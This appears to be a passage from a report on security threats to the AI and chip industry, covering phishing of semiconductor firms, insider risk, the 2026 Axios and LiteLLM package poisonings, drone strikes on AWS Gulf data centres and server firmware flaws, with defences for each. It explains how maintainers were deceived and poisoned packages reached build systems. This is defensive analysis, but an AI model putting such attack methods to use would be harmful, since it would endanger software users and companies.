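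| UNK_FistBump, May–June 2025 | Recruiters at companies that make, package, test or supply chips | A graduate student's job application | None reported |

Particle News, a news aggregator, gives an estimate of 15 to 20 targets. No theft has been publicly confirmed in any of these campaigns. UNK_DropPitch came closest, because Proofpoint saw typing errors in its commands, which suggests a person was typing them. The group installed another remote-control program when a machine looked interesting. However, Proofpoint does not say whose machines these were, and they may have belonged to security researchers, who often run malicious software on their own test machines to study it.

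The choice of targets is more informative than their number. The Japan Times (2025) quotes Proofpoint's Mark Kelly as saying that the attackers had gone after organisations his company had never seen targeted before. An investment analyst has no chip designs but may know which factory is behind schedule and who has ordered most of next year's production. Tom's Hardware also reports a June 2025 campaign by a group called Amoeba against a chemical company that the chip industry depends on.

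Recruiters are hard to protect because they have to open files from strangers. UNK_FistBump sent its applications from hijacked accounts at Taiwanese universities, so recruiters who checked the sender's address would have found nothing wrong. A company can have applicants submit CVs through a web form that converts them to plain text or images, and can keep recruiters' computers off the design network. Either measure is more reliable than telling recruiters to be suspicious. The passkeys that protect policy experts would have helped only against UNK_SparkyCarp's relayed login.

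Proofpoint thinks export controls have made chip intelligence a higher priority for China, which wants to depend less on foreign suppliers. This is an inference from the targets and the timing, but it is consistent with a sales ban making chip designs more valuable. Phishing has also risen because newer groups have appeared in the email traffic Proofpoint watches, while many established Chinese groups now break in through routers and similar equipment, according to the company.

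The groups also target more than one industry. UNK_DropPitch used related servers in June 2025 against American universities and think tanks. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026) describes a group that probably only breaks into email accounts, and whose infrastructure Proofpoint had also documented. Citizen Lab suggests that this group may work under contract and that other groups use the access it gains. If so, a chip company that finds a stolen mailbox cannot tell from the intruder's past behavior how another group will use the contents.

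### What network defences miss about insiders

An employee authorized to open the designs passes every login check and works on a company laptop from the usual place. This is why RAND's scale places insiders at the same level as major criminal groups. NXP warned investors that employees and contractors could disclose or misappropriate its technology, and listed employee malfeasance among its security risks.

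Screening before hiring can catch false qualifications, serious debts and undeclared work for a competitor. It is little help in predicting what an employee will do three years later, if they have a grievance or a foreign service threatens a relative. Excluding people by nationality would be worse, because the company would lose good engineers and still be exposed to a local employee who needs money. Companies would do better to screen everyone who will handle their most valuable files by the same criteria, and to repeat the check every few years.

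Monitoring can look for changes in behaviour, such as an engineer who suddenly copies files from other people's projects. Because spies are rare, most of the people it flags are likely to be innocent. Suppose that five of 10,000 employees are copying designs for somebody else, and that each year the monitoring flags four of them along with 1% of the honest staff. About 100 of the 104 flagged employees would then have done nothing wrong. A flag is therefore a reason to ask what the files were for. Treating it as an accusation would anger innocent staff, some of whom would leave for a competitor.

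Limiting what any one person can take helps more. Engineers who work on one block of a chip rarely need the source code of all the others. Somebody tracing a fault may need several for a week, though, and the company has to be able to grant that access quickly. Access should end the day somebody leaves, and a manager should look at what they copied in the previous couple of months. People can still photograph the screen with a phone, which no network monitor will record. Some companies print the user's name faintly across sensitive documents, which makes a photograph risky to pass on.

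## Poisoned software packages: Axios and LiteLLM

An attacker who secretly changes software that thousands of companies use can get into many of them at once, without breaking into each one as hackers did at NXP, because the companies' own computers download the changed version. In March 2026, two groups did this a week apart, to packages called LiteLLM and Axios.

### How one maintainer's account reaches thousands of companies

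A package is reusable software that other programs download and include automatically. Krebs on Security's *18 Popular Code Packages Hacked, Rigged to Steal Crypto* (2025) gives the example of a developer who needs a form on a website and takes a ready-made package from NPM instead of writing one. NPM is the central hub for packages in the programming language JavaScript. PyPI is the equivalent for Python, which most AI researchers use. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after the packages, and one maintainer's login is often enough to publish a new version.

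Packages also include other packages. If a program uses 20 packages and each of them uses ten more, the program contains up to 220, most of which its developers never chose. If each package has two maintainers, up to 440 outsiders can change what the program does.

Most companies assemble their software on a build system, a set of computers that downloads packages, combines them with the company's own code, tests the result and publishes it. Unless the company has specified a version of a package, the build system may download the newest. It also tends to hold the passwords and keys it needs for publishing. A poisoned package can therefore be running on the system that holds a company's most useful keys within minutes of the package's release.

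In September 2025, attackers phished one maintainer, Josh Junon, with a relayed login like TA419's and altered at least 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. They used the altered packages only to redirect cryptocurrency payments.

Two older cases show what a more patient attacker can do. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, an American maker of network software. About 18,000 customers received the updates, and the hackers spied on a small share of them, including US government departments. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on most Linux systems. The contributor who added it, under the name Jia Tan, had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust. Many people suspect a state, but nobody has publicly established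 who Jia Tan was.

### The deception of Axios's maintainer

Axios, which is unrelated to the news site of the same name, helps programs send and fetch data over the web. About two weeks before the attack, somebody posing as a company's founder contacted Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. According to Saayman's account, copied in Solar Designer's *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), a post to a security mailing list, the attackers invited him to a real workspace on Slack, a chat service for teams. It had the company's branding, plausible posts, and what he presumes were fake profiles of the company's staff and of other maintainers. The attackers then held a video meeting that several people seemed to attend. Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date and installed the missing item, which was a trojan. The attackers used it to get into his NPM account.

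Calling the real founder would have exposed the fraud, as it would have in the TA419 case. Installing updates only from the software maker's own site, and never in response to a prompt during a meeting, would also have worked and is simpler.

The attackers put the malware in a separate package, which had appeared on NPM about 18 hours earlier, and changed Axios to require it. NPM lets a package run a script when someone installs it, and this package's script downloaded a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux, then tried to delete itself and cover its traces. Developers became victims by installing Axios, even if they never used it.

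The first poisoned version appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and a second at about 01:00. Users began posting warnings at about the same time, but the attackers deleted the posts through Saayman's account. Another contributor repeated the warning at 01:38 and contacted NPM directly, and NPM removed both versions at 03:15. The exposure lasted nearly three hours, including more than two hours after the first detections.

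Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group, on the same day. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) gives two kinds of evidence for this. The backdoor was a new version of one Google had seen the group use before, and it identified itself to its server in the same unusual way. The attackers' server had also received connections from an address the group had used before, which belonged to a commercial VPN, a service that hides its users' location. The backdoor is the better evidence, since other customers may share the VPN address.

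### What OpenAI exposed and what it lost

One of the systems that downloaded the bad version was used to sign OpenAI's Mac apps. Signing an app adds a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make, which lets a Mac check who made the app and whether anyone has changed it since. The system had access to the certificate for ChatGPT's desktop app and three other products. Hackers with the certificate could have made fake OpenAI apps that looked genuine to a Mac, as *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (Axios, 2026) explains. A spy could have used a fake ChatGPT app to target people who are too careful to open strange attachments.

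The certificate was exposed, but there is no public evidence that anyone stole it. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware "likely" did not take it, partly because of the order in which the system carried out its steps. OpenAI did not publish the records behind this conclusion, so outsiders cannot check it. The company still acted as if the certificate had been stolen. It replaced the certificate, worked with Apple to stop new apps signed with the old one from passing Apple's checks, and gave users until 8 May to update. OpenAI found no sign that anybody had seen customers' data or altered its software.

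Six weeks after the Axios attack, malware from TanStack, another set of poisoned JavaScript packages, reached two OpenAI employees' computers. This time the malware copied "limited credential material" from internal code repositories that the two employees could access, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Those repositories also contained signing certificates, so OpenAI had to replace its certificates again. It has seen no misuse of what the attackers took. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the same wave of attacks poisoned more than 170 NPM packages and the French laboratory Mistral AI's own Python package.

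### LiteLLM and the breach at Mercor

LiteLLM lets a program switch between AI models from different companies. It needs the program's access keys for each company, which makes it a convenient place to steal keys. The company BerriAI maintains LiteLLM and sells a version to businesses.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. TeamPCP, a criminal group that became prominent in late 2025, had broken into Trivy's project before 1 March. Aqua, the company behind Trivy, replaced its passwords and keys, but not all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's explanation that the attackers could have used a key that still worked to copy the new ones. TeamPCP poisoned Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, which gave the group the password that LiteLLM used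 to publish on PyPI, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026). On 24 March the group published two versions of LiteLLM that stole logins and keys.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, noticed the theft because the package crashed on his computer. The theft might have lasted longer if TeamPCP's software had not caused the crash.

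According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written for LiteLLM's users, gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI blocked the versions and published a timeline. PyPI also used its figure to estimate how many users install the newest version. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or about 258,000 times in 152 minutes. The 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions were 46% of that total.

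Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because one build system can download a package many times a day. A better indication of the damage came in August, when the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business and Samsung (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026). The thieves may not have entered all 2,488 companies' networks, since a domain can appear in the archive because of one contractor's saved login.

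Mercor, a start-up that hires experts to help train and test AI models for customers including OpenAI, was the victim closest to the AI laboratories. A company like this sees what its customers want their next models to learn. According to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, Mercor confirmed a security incident and said it was one of thousands of firms affected by the LiteLLM attack.

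What the attackers took is much less certain. Lapsus$, the name used by the hackers who once broke into Nvidia, claimed about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). People selling stolen data have reason to exaggerate how much they have. The group released a sample that included internal Slack messages, but SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that nobody has explained how Lapsus$ got data from an attack by TeamPCP.

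The Next Web (2026), citing Wired, reported that the thieves may have obtained details of how leading models are trained. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack* reported that the pause left some of Mercor's contractors for Meta unable to log hours, and that OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether any of its training data was exposed.

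### Why a criminal attack matters for espionage

TeamPCP seems to have wanted money, but a state could have used the same route to Mercor and read the same files. It might not need to carry out the attack itself, because an intelligence service can buy stolen secrets, and Google warned that hundreds of thousands of them could be circulating after the March attacks. A service interested in one laboratory would only need the few logins that belong to that laboratory's suppliers.

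An attacker's motive is also hard to identify at first. UNC1069 works for money, according to Google, although it has links to a state. TeamPCP is a criminal group, but researchers at the security company Aikido believe it also spread software that erases computers in Iran, which brings in no ransom. Datadog Security Labs (2026) judged with "reasonable confidence" that the Axios and TeamPCP attacks were unrelated, but a company hit by both in one week could not have known that.

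OpenAI could not know on 31 March whether its attackers wanted cryptocurrency or its signing certificate. Either way, the right response was to replace everything the malware could have reached. A company that first waits to find out who attacked it gives the attackers more time to use what they took.

### What the publisher of a package can do

**Protected accounts.** A passkey would have stopped the phishing of Junon, who typed a one-time code into a fake page. It would probably not have stopped either of the March attacks. Saayman's attackers controlled the computer he logged in on. LiteLLM's accounts had a second login step, but the stolen publishing password bypassed it, according to Rankiteo's *LiteLLM and Berri AI*. Requiring a second maintainer to approve each release from another computer would be safer for a package as widely used as Axios, but many packages don't have a second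 active maintainer.

**Short-lived publishing credentials.** LiteLLM's publishing password worked until somebody cancelled it. PyPI's alternative, called Trusted Publishers, works in four steps:

1. The maintainers tell PyPI which build system may publish the package.
2. For each release, the company that hosts the build system confirms to PyPI which project is running.
3. PyPI issues a credential that expires soon afterwards.
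4. The build system uses the credential to upload the package.

With this method, TeamPCP would have had no lasting password to steal. But malware running inside the release job could still request a fresh credential, so Trivy should have run outside that job. The method would have protected Axios only if NPM had also refused releases published directly from Saayman's account.

**Signed records of how software was built.** The build system can also sign a statement about where a package came from:

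s = Sign(k; H(f), r, v)

Here f is the finished package, H(f) is its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file), r is the location of the source code, v is the version of that code, and k is a secret key. A user's computer can check the signature, calculate the downloaded file's hash, and compare r with the project's real address.

TeamPCP uploaded its versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that they matched no release in the project's public code. A computer set to require a signed record would have rejected them, and also the bad Axios versions if the attackers published those from outside the build system. This check only works for projects that sign all their releases, and LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, which produces such records, only after the attack.

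After March, LiteLLM also separated its tests from its release system and began to sign its Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software). An attacker still got through in October, using a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. The team noticed and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The attacker used the key to get the logins of the project's owner and then of two engineers. Releases had previously needed approval from an account tied to one laptop in the office. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the team had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that two engineers could send out fixes every day. The attacker used one stolen login to start a poisoned release and another to approve it.

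LiteLLM's incident reports (2026) acknowledge that the company's "own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was genuine, but the build record for the Docker image named the source as "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI", the real project. The build record therefore protected only users whose computers compared the names, and a person would easily miss the hyphen. Signed records also give no protection when the malicious code is in the official source, as some of it was in XZ Utils.

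### What the user of a package can do

**Fixed versions.** A company can keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package it uses, including the ones that other packages bring in. Its build system then ignores new releases until somebody changes the list. LangWatch's *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* (2026) says that this kept the bad version out of its products. OpenAI's signing system instead used a label that can move to a newer version, and OpenAI named this as one of two causes of the Axios incident. Fixed versions take little work to set up, but somebody has to update the list, and anyone who did so during the three hours when a malicious version was available could still have installed the malware.

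**A delay before updates.** The other cause OpenAI named was that its system had no minimum age for new packages. PyPI gives the example of a three-day delay, which makes a computer ignore anything published in the past three days. TeamPCP's attack on Telnyx, another Python package, and the October attack on LiteLLM were also short enough for such a delay to work.

| Poisoned software | How long it was available | Would a three-day delay have kept it out? |
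|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| Axios, March 2026 | 2 hours 54 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Yes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About nine months | No |

A delay would have stopped the noisy attacks, which stole as many passwords as possible, but missed the two quiet ones, which look most like the work of an intelligence service. An attacker who knows about the delay can also write malware that does nothing for the first week. A delay is still worth having, because states will use a noisy method when it is good enough, as UNC1069 did.

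Delaying updates also delays security fixes. A rough model of the yearly cost of a delay of d days is

C(d) = A × P(T > d) + B × d

where A is the expected loss from poisoned releases without any delay, T is the time it takes someone to remove one, and B is the cost of leaving known flaws open for a day longer. In the four cases from 2026, T was under four hours, so one day removes nearly all of the first term. Going from one day to 14 barely reduces it further, but makes the second term 14 times as large. A delay of one to three days therefore seems about right for most companies.

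Fixes for serious flaws should skip the delay. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already do this by default. LiteLLM's security blog (2026) warns that attackers can use AI agents to work out how to exploit a flaw from its published fix before users have updated. The company plans to send its most urgent fixes privately to some organisations first, which helps them but leaves everyone else waiting without knowing about the flaw.

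Delays can still work if every ordinary user waits three days, because security companies would continue to scan new packages automatically. Detection might take longer without early installers like McMahon, whose crash raised the alarm about LiteLLM, which is a reason to choose three days over one.

OpenAI's second incident shows that a defence has to be in place on every computer. The company was still introducing the delay after the Axios attack when the TanStack malware arrived, and the two employees' computers did not have it yet.

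**Isolated build machines.** A company can split its build system so that the computers that download packages hold no valuable keys, and the computer that signs the finished product downloads nothing. This would have protected OpenAI's certificate without relying on lucky timing, and kept LiteLLM's publishing password away from Trivy. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes how two of the software company's build jobs installed the bad LiteLLM but had access only to passwords for testing, which Comet replaced within hours.

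Isolating the signing key helps protect it from theft, but doesn't stop malware from changing an app while the first computer is building it. The second computer will then sign the altered app. SolarWinds signed its poisoned updates this way. A company can check for such changes by building the app on two separate systems and comparing the hashes, though making the two builds identical takes some work.

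Using fewer packages also helps. LiteLLM was unaffected when attackers poisoned Mistral's package in May, because it contacts Mistral's service directly without installing the package. Code that a company writes itself can also have flaws, so replacing packages with in-house code makes more sense for a few simple functions than for encryption.

### Who should pay for the security of shared packages

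Maintainers are in the best position to secure a package, but many are unpaid. A spare hardware key costs less than $100, so companies could easily give one to every maintainer of an important package. It is harder to find someone with the time to review releases, answer reports of flaws at night and cancel old passwords. A volunteer with a job and a family can reasonably refuse to do this for companies worth billions.

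Large users could pay for that time. If 5,000 companies that depend on a package each gave $100 a year, the $500,000 would employ two or three engineers, one of whom could approve the others' releases. But each company gets the same protection if it lets the others pay. Companies that pay would also expect something in return, and some maintainers would prefer to stay independent.

Paying the hubs has an advantage over paying individual projects, because one improvement to a hub protects every package on it. For example, PyPI took 72 minutes after the first report to block the bad versions of LiteLLM, which were being downloaded about 780 times a minute. Blocking them within 12 minutes would have prevented roughly 47,000 downloads. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and depends on outside researchers for much of its scanning. Two of the people who handled the March attacks work for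 the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit that runs PyPI. Their jobs are funded by a grant-making project called Alpha-Omega, but work this essential should not depend on a grant.

Microsoft owns NPM through its subsidiary GitHub, so there is less reason to ask for donations. Microsoft can afford the staff, and could require a second approval for the few hundred most popular packages. It would need to help projects with only one maintainer, because the rule would otherwise stop their updates.

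LiteLLM differs because a company runs it. The company had customers, a director of security, outside auditors and rewards for people who report flaws, but an attacker still got in because nobody cancelled a key. Its customers should pay for its security through the price of the product. In October the businesses that used its private version were unaffected, which gives companies a reason to pay for a safer copy of their own. But Mercor's customers were exposed through software that Mercor had chosen, so a laboratory that pays only for its own copy is still at risk from the copies its suppliers use. AI laboratories therefore have a selfish reason to fund the free version as well, and to ask suppliers how they install their packages before sending them training data.

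## Attacks on data centres and their equipment

An attack that wrecks a data centre is much harder to recover from than a poisoned package, which a company can usually deal with by replacing its software and keys. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that this was the first known military disruption of a major US technology company's data centre.

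### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

AWS divides its computing into regions, and each region into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centres with their own power and cooling. The region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three. Status notices from AWS (2026) give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Objects hit a data centre in one zone and start a fire; the fire department cuts the power | |
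| 2 March | A second zone loses power | A drone strike nearby damages a data centre, and one zone loses power |
| April | By the end of the month, the region cannot reliably run customers' software | A second zone fails and the whole region becomes unavailable |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in the first zone | AWS gives up on data held only in this region |

Both regions were still on AWS's list of disruptions in mid-November.

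At first AWS described a "localized power issue" and expected to recover within hours. About 35 hours after its first notice it confirmed that drones were responsible, and by 30 April it expected repairs to take several months. From early March it urged customers to move their work elsewhere. Most customers in Bahrain did so before the second zone failed. The rest, who had waited for the repairs, lost whatever they had not copied to another region.

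Losing one zone did little harm to customers who used several. S3, Amazon's file storage service, can survive the loss of a zone and kept working normally on 1 March. After the second zone went down, many attempts to store or fetch files failed, and customers could not start new virtual machines anywhere in the UAE region. By 3 March, S3 could return newly stored files, but many older ones were on equipment that was still down. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* lists three large Emirati banks, two payments firms and the ride-sharing company Careem among those affected. Amazon's main services for building and running AI models, SageMaker and Bedrock, also failed in both regions.

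There is little doubt that Iran was responsible. It was firing at Gulf states that host American forces, in retaliation for US and Israeli attacks, and its Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Guard announced in July that it had destroyed the hub with cruise missiles, but this later claim is less certain. Amazon's September notice covers only the damage in March and April, and customers would not have noticed another strike because the region was already unavailable by July.

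### Whether AI was the reason

The Guard's stated reason was that AWS runs work for the US military in Bahrain. AWS declined to comment on this. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that sensitive government work stays in US-only facilities, though some contractors' data might have been at the sites. If he is right, Iran may have overestimated how much sensitive work was there. As with policy institutes, an attacker may choose a data centre because of what it believes is there, even if that belief is wrong.

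The military work may have included AI. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* treats the strikes as a sign of AI's importance in the American war effort, because the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude. The military has not said whether the strikes affected its operations. AI is a possible reason for the attack, but Iran could have chosen the same buildings for their ordinary military data, or because they were large, American and within range.

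In April, Iran made a threat that was more clearly about AI. Its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, a computing cluster under construction for OpenAI and its partners, as a possible target. The video included a map captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The motive is still mixed, because the site is near an air base that hosts US troops and that Iran has attacked. Until then, the wish to slow a rival's AI had been a mostly theoretical motive, but the video shows that a state at war has publicly considered destroying an AI cluster.

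### Copies in other regions, spare capacity and practice

Availability zones protect well against fires and power cuts, which seldom affect two zones at once. If each of a region's three zones has an independent 1% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing two or more is only about 0.03%. If there is instead a 1% chance of a war in which an attacker hits one zone, and half the time goes on to hit a second, the chance of losing two is 0.5%, about 17 times higher.

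All the zones in an AWS region are within 100 kilometres of each other, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). This lets programs in different zones exchange data quickly, but it also puts the zones within range of the same drones. The sites' guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders and cannot stop a missile.

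The main protection against a regional attack is a copy of the data in a different region. A company that copies its data abroad every hour loses at most about an hour's work. Some companies cannot do this because their regulator requires them to keep certain data in the country, and Bahrain has only one AWS region. A regulator could allow an encrypted copy abroad while the company keeps the key at home, preferably in more than one building. That would have protected a Bahraini bank's records without letting the foreign data centre's operator read them.

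A company also needs computers to run the copy on. If n zones of equal size share the work evenly, they can absorb the loss of k zones only if the share of capacity in use, u, satisfies

u ≤ (n − k) / n

With three zones, each can be two-thirds full if the company wants to survive the loss of one, but only one-third full if it wants to survive the loss of two. The second arrangement needs twice as much equipment for the same work. After the first strike, AWS warned that customers moving to the other zones might face delays or have to choose a different type of machine. Renting in a distant region is usually cheaper than keeping equipment idle, as long as the region has enough spare capacity when everyone moves there at once. A company can reserve some of that capacity in advance for its essential services.

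Companies also need to test that they can recover from their backups. Amazon's services for storing passwords and encryption keys were among those disrupted in both regions, so a company with a complete backup in Frankfurt could not have read it if the only key was in Bahrain. A written recovery plan can easily miss this problem, but a drill in which staff start everything from the copies, without touching the original site, would probably reveal it. One drill a year would catch most such mistakes.

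### Why a training cluster is harder to duplicate

Backup capacity is harder to arrange for AI training than for a bank's website, a second copy of which can run on a few rented machines. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in one cluster, and few other places have that many free. The first phase of the UAE project, a one-gigawatt cluster, will cost $30 billion, and a second cluster kept idle as a backup would cost about as much again.

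Training is also hard to spread over several sites. The chips work on different pieces of data, and after each step they have to combine the corrections they calculated. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would produce two terabytes of corrections per step. Sending them to another city over a link of 400 gigabits a second would take 40 seconds, while the calculation itself might take ten. Developers can train across sites by laying faster links, compressing the corrections or combining them less often, but this is slower or more expensive, and they have to design for it from the start.

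A cheap precaution is to keep a recent copy of the model on another continent. Developers already save regular snapshots of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a ten-terabyte checkpoint takes a little over two hours to send over a ten-gigabit link. After a strike, the developer would lose a few hours of training, but finding another cluster could take months. Thieves could also steal the weights from the extra copy, so the developer should encrypt it and keep the key somewhere else.

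Running a finished model is much easier to move, because each copy needs far fewer chips and the copies do not have to work together. This matters for the UAE, which planned to put its whole project on one five-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials were revising that plan, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* adds that officials are considering missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned, though the details are under continuous review.

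If the UAE split the campus into ten equal sites, a strike that destroyed one would remove a tenth of the capacity instead of perhaps most of it. But the country would have ten places to defend, and it would be harder to use all the chips for one training run. Dispersal therefore suits a country that mainly wants to serve models to its ministries and companies. A company cannot buy its own air defences, so the sites' protection from missiles depends largely on whether the government treats them as critical infrastructure.

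### The management controller

A drone strike is obvious, but an attacker who alters the software built into servers might control them for years without anyone noticing, or shut down thousands of them whenever it chooses.

The most useful part to alter is probably the management controller, a small computer on the server's main board. It has its own processor, memory and usually its own network connection, and it runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the main system is off. Data centres need it so that administrators can remotely restart a server, see its screen, install a new operating system and update its firmware, the built-in software that runs below the operating system.

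An intruder in the controller can do all of this too. Antivirus software runs on the main system and normally cannot inspect the controller. Wiping the server's disks does not remove malicious firmware, because the controller stores its firmware in separate memory. This is a particular risk for companies that rent out whole servers, since one customer could leave malicious firmware on a server that the next customer uses. These companies should check or reinstall the firmware between customers.

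Server makers often buy the controller's software from a specialist, so one mistake can affect many brands. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software from the American company AMI. Anyone who could reach a vulnerable controller over the network could get past its login and take full control. The flaw affected servers from several makers, including HPE and Asus. In June 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used. The list does not identify the attackers or their victims, so the entry does not show that an AI data centre was attacked.

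Each server maker first had to build AMI's fix into the firmware for its own models and test it, and each data centre operator then had to install that firmware on every affected machine. If the maker takes two months and the operator one, the servers stay vulnerable for three months after the flaw becomes public.

In the meantime, an operator can reduce the danger by putting the controllers on a separate network that only a few administrators' computers can reach. This would stop most attacks over the network. But programs on a server can often communicate with its controller through an internal connection, so an intruder with administrator rights on the server may still get into the controller. Operators should turn that connection off where they do not need it.

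### Gladstone AI's claims about Chinese components

The AMI flaw was, as far as anyone knows, accidental, and the software came from an American company. Gladstone AI, a US company that advises on the security risks of AI, warned in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that leading American data centres depend on parts made mostly or only in China, and that China could exploit this for spying or sabotage. The report also described an attack that would cost about $20,000 and could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year.

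The dependence on Chinese parts is the easiest claim to check, because any operator can look at its own orders and delivery times. It is worrying even without tampering, because if an attack destroyed a data centre's transformers, the Chinese government could delay shipments of replacements from China. Keeping spares of the parts with the longest delivery times would help in that case, and after a drone strike or an ordinary fire.

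The $20,000 attack is much harder to judge. Gladstone withheld the method, which is sensible if it works, but outsiders therefore cannot test it. The report relies heavily on interviews with unnamed people. They may know things that nobody can publish, but they may also repeat rumours or describe a risk as if it had already happened. Their testimony is a good reason for an operator to ask Gladstone for a private briefing and test its own equipment, but a weak basis for telling the public that American data centres already contain Chinese sabotage devices.

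No such sabotage of an AI data centre appears to have been publicly confirmed. This is only modest evidence that none has taken place, because a state would want to save a hidden switch for a crisis. But if a manufacturer installed the same switch in thousands of devices, researchers would have thousands of chances to find it, and a single discovery could drive away customers around the world.

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spy chips on server boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that some of these boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied the report, and US and British agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Nobody has publicly produced such a chip, but Bloomberg stood by its story.

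The best-documented weakness here is a flaw in American software that attackers have used. Replacing every Chinese part would take years and would not have removed that flaw. Operators would do better to start with measures that work wherever a part was made.

### What equipment checks can and cannot detect

A device can check the maker's signature on new firmware and refuse anything without a valid one, which stops an attacker from installing altered firmware. This check would not have kept out the AMI flaw, because the vulnerable version was genuine. An old version also keeps its valid signature after the maker fixes a flaw, so the device has to refuse earlier versions too. Otherwise an attacker can reinstall the flawed version.

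**Checks at start-up.** Many servers have a security chip that records what runs when they start. The chip holds a number r, which begins at zero. Before each piece of firmware f runs, the piece before it updates the number:

r_new = H(r_old, f)

H is a hash, as in the signed records for packages. The final number depends on every piece and on their order, so changing one piece changes the number. The chip signs this number and sends it to the operator's computer, which compares it with the expected value and keeps the server off the network if the two differ. No earlier piece can check the first one, so makers usually put it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

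The check shows only that the firmware is the expected version. The numbers will still match if the maker's own version contains a flaw or a back door, if someone has added a part to the board without changing the firmware, or if an intruder breaks in after the server has started. The management controller needs its own check because it starts before the main system.

A component record lists the parts and software in each server, with their makers and versions. When Eclypsium disclosed the AMI flaw, an operator with good records could have found the affected servers in minutes instead of having to ask each server maker. But the supplier writes the record, so it will not list a part that somebody added secretly.

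Technicians can find some tampering by photographing or X-raying a board and comparing it with one they trust. They cannot do this for every server, and sampling is likely to find rare tampering only if the sample is large. If ten of 10,000 servers contain an extra chip, inspecting 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, the operator would have to inspect about 2,600. These figures assume that the technicians recognise the chip when they see it, but an attacker who has stolen the board's design could disguise it more easily. Technicians would almost certainly miss a change inside an ordinary-looking chip.

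| Measure | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Firmware that an outsider has altered | Flaws in genuine firmware; anything signed with a stolen key |
| Checks at start-up | Firmware that differs from the expected version | Altered hardware; attacks after the server has started |
| Component records | Servers with a part that has a known flaw | Parts that are missing from the record |
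| Inspection | Extra or swapped parts on the boards inspected | Changes inside a chip; boards outside the sample |
| Monitoring controllers' network traffic | A controller that contacts an unfamiliar address | Malicious code that stays silent |

The last measure is cheap and does not depend on knowing how an attacker got in. A management controller almost never needs to contact the internet, so an operator can block such connections and investigate any attempt. This makes spies easier to catch than saboteurs, because spies need to get data out, while a saboteur's code can be set to run on a certain date.

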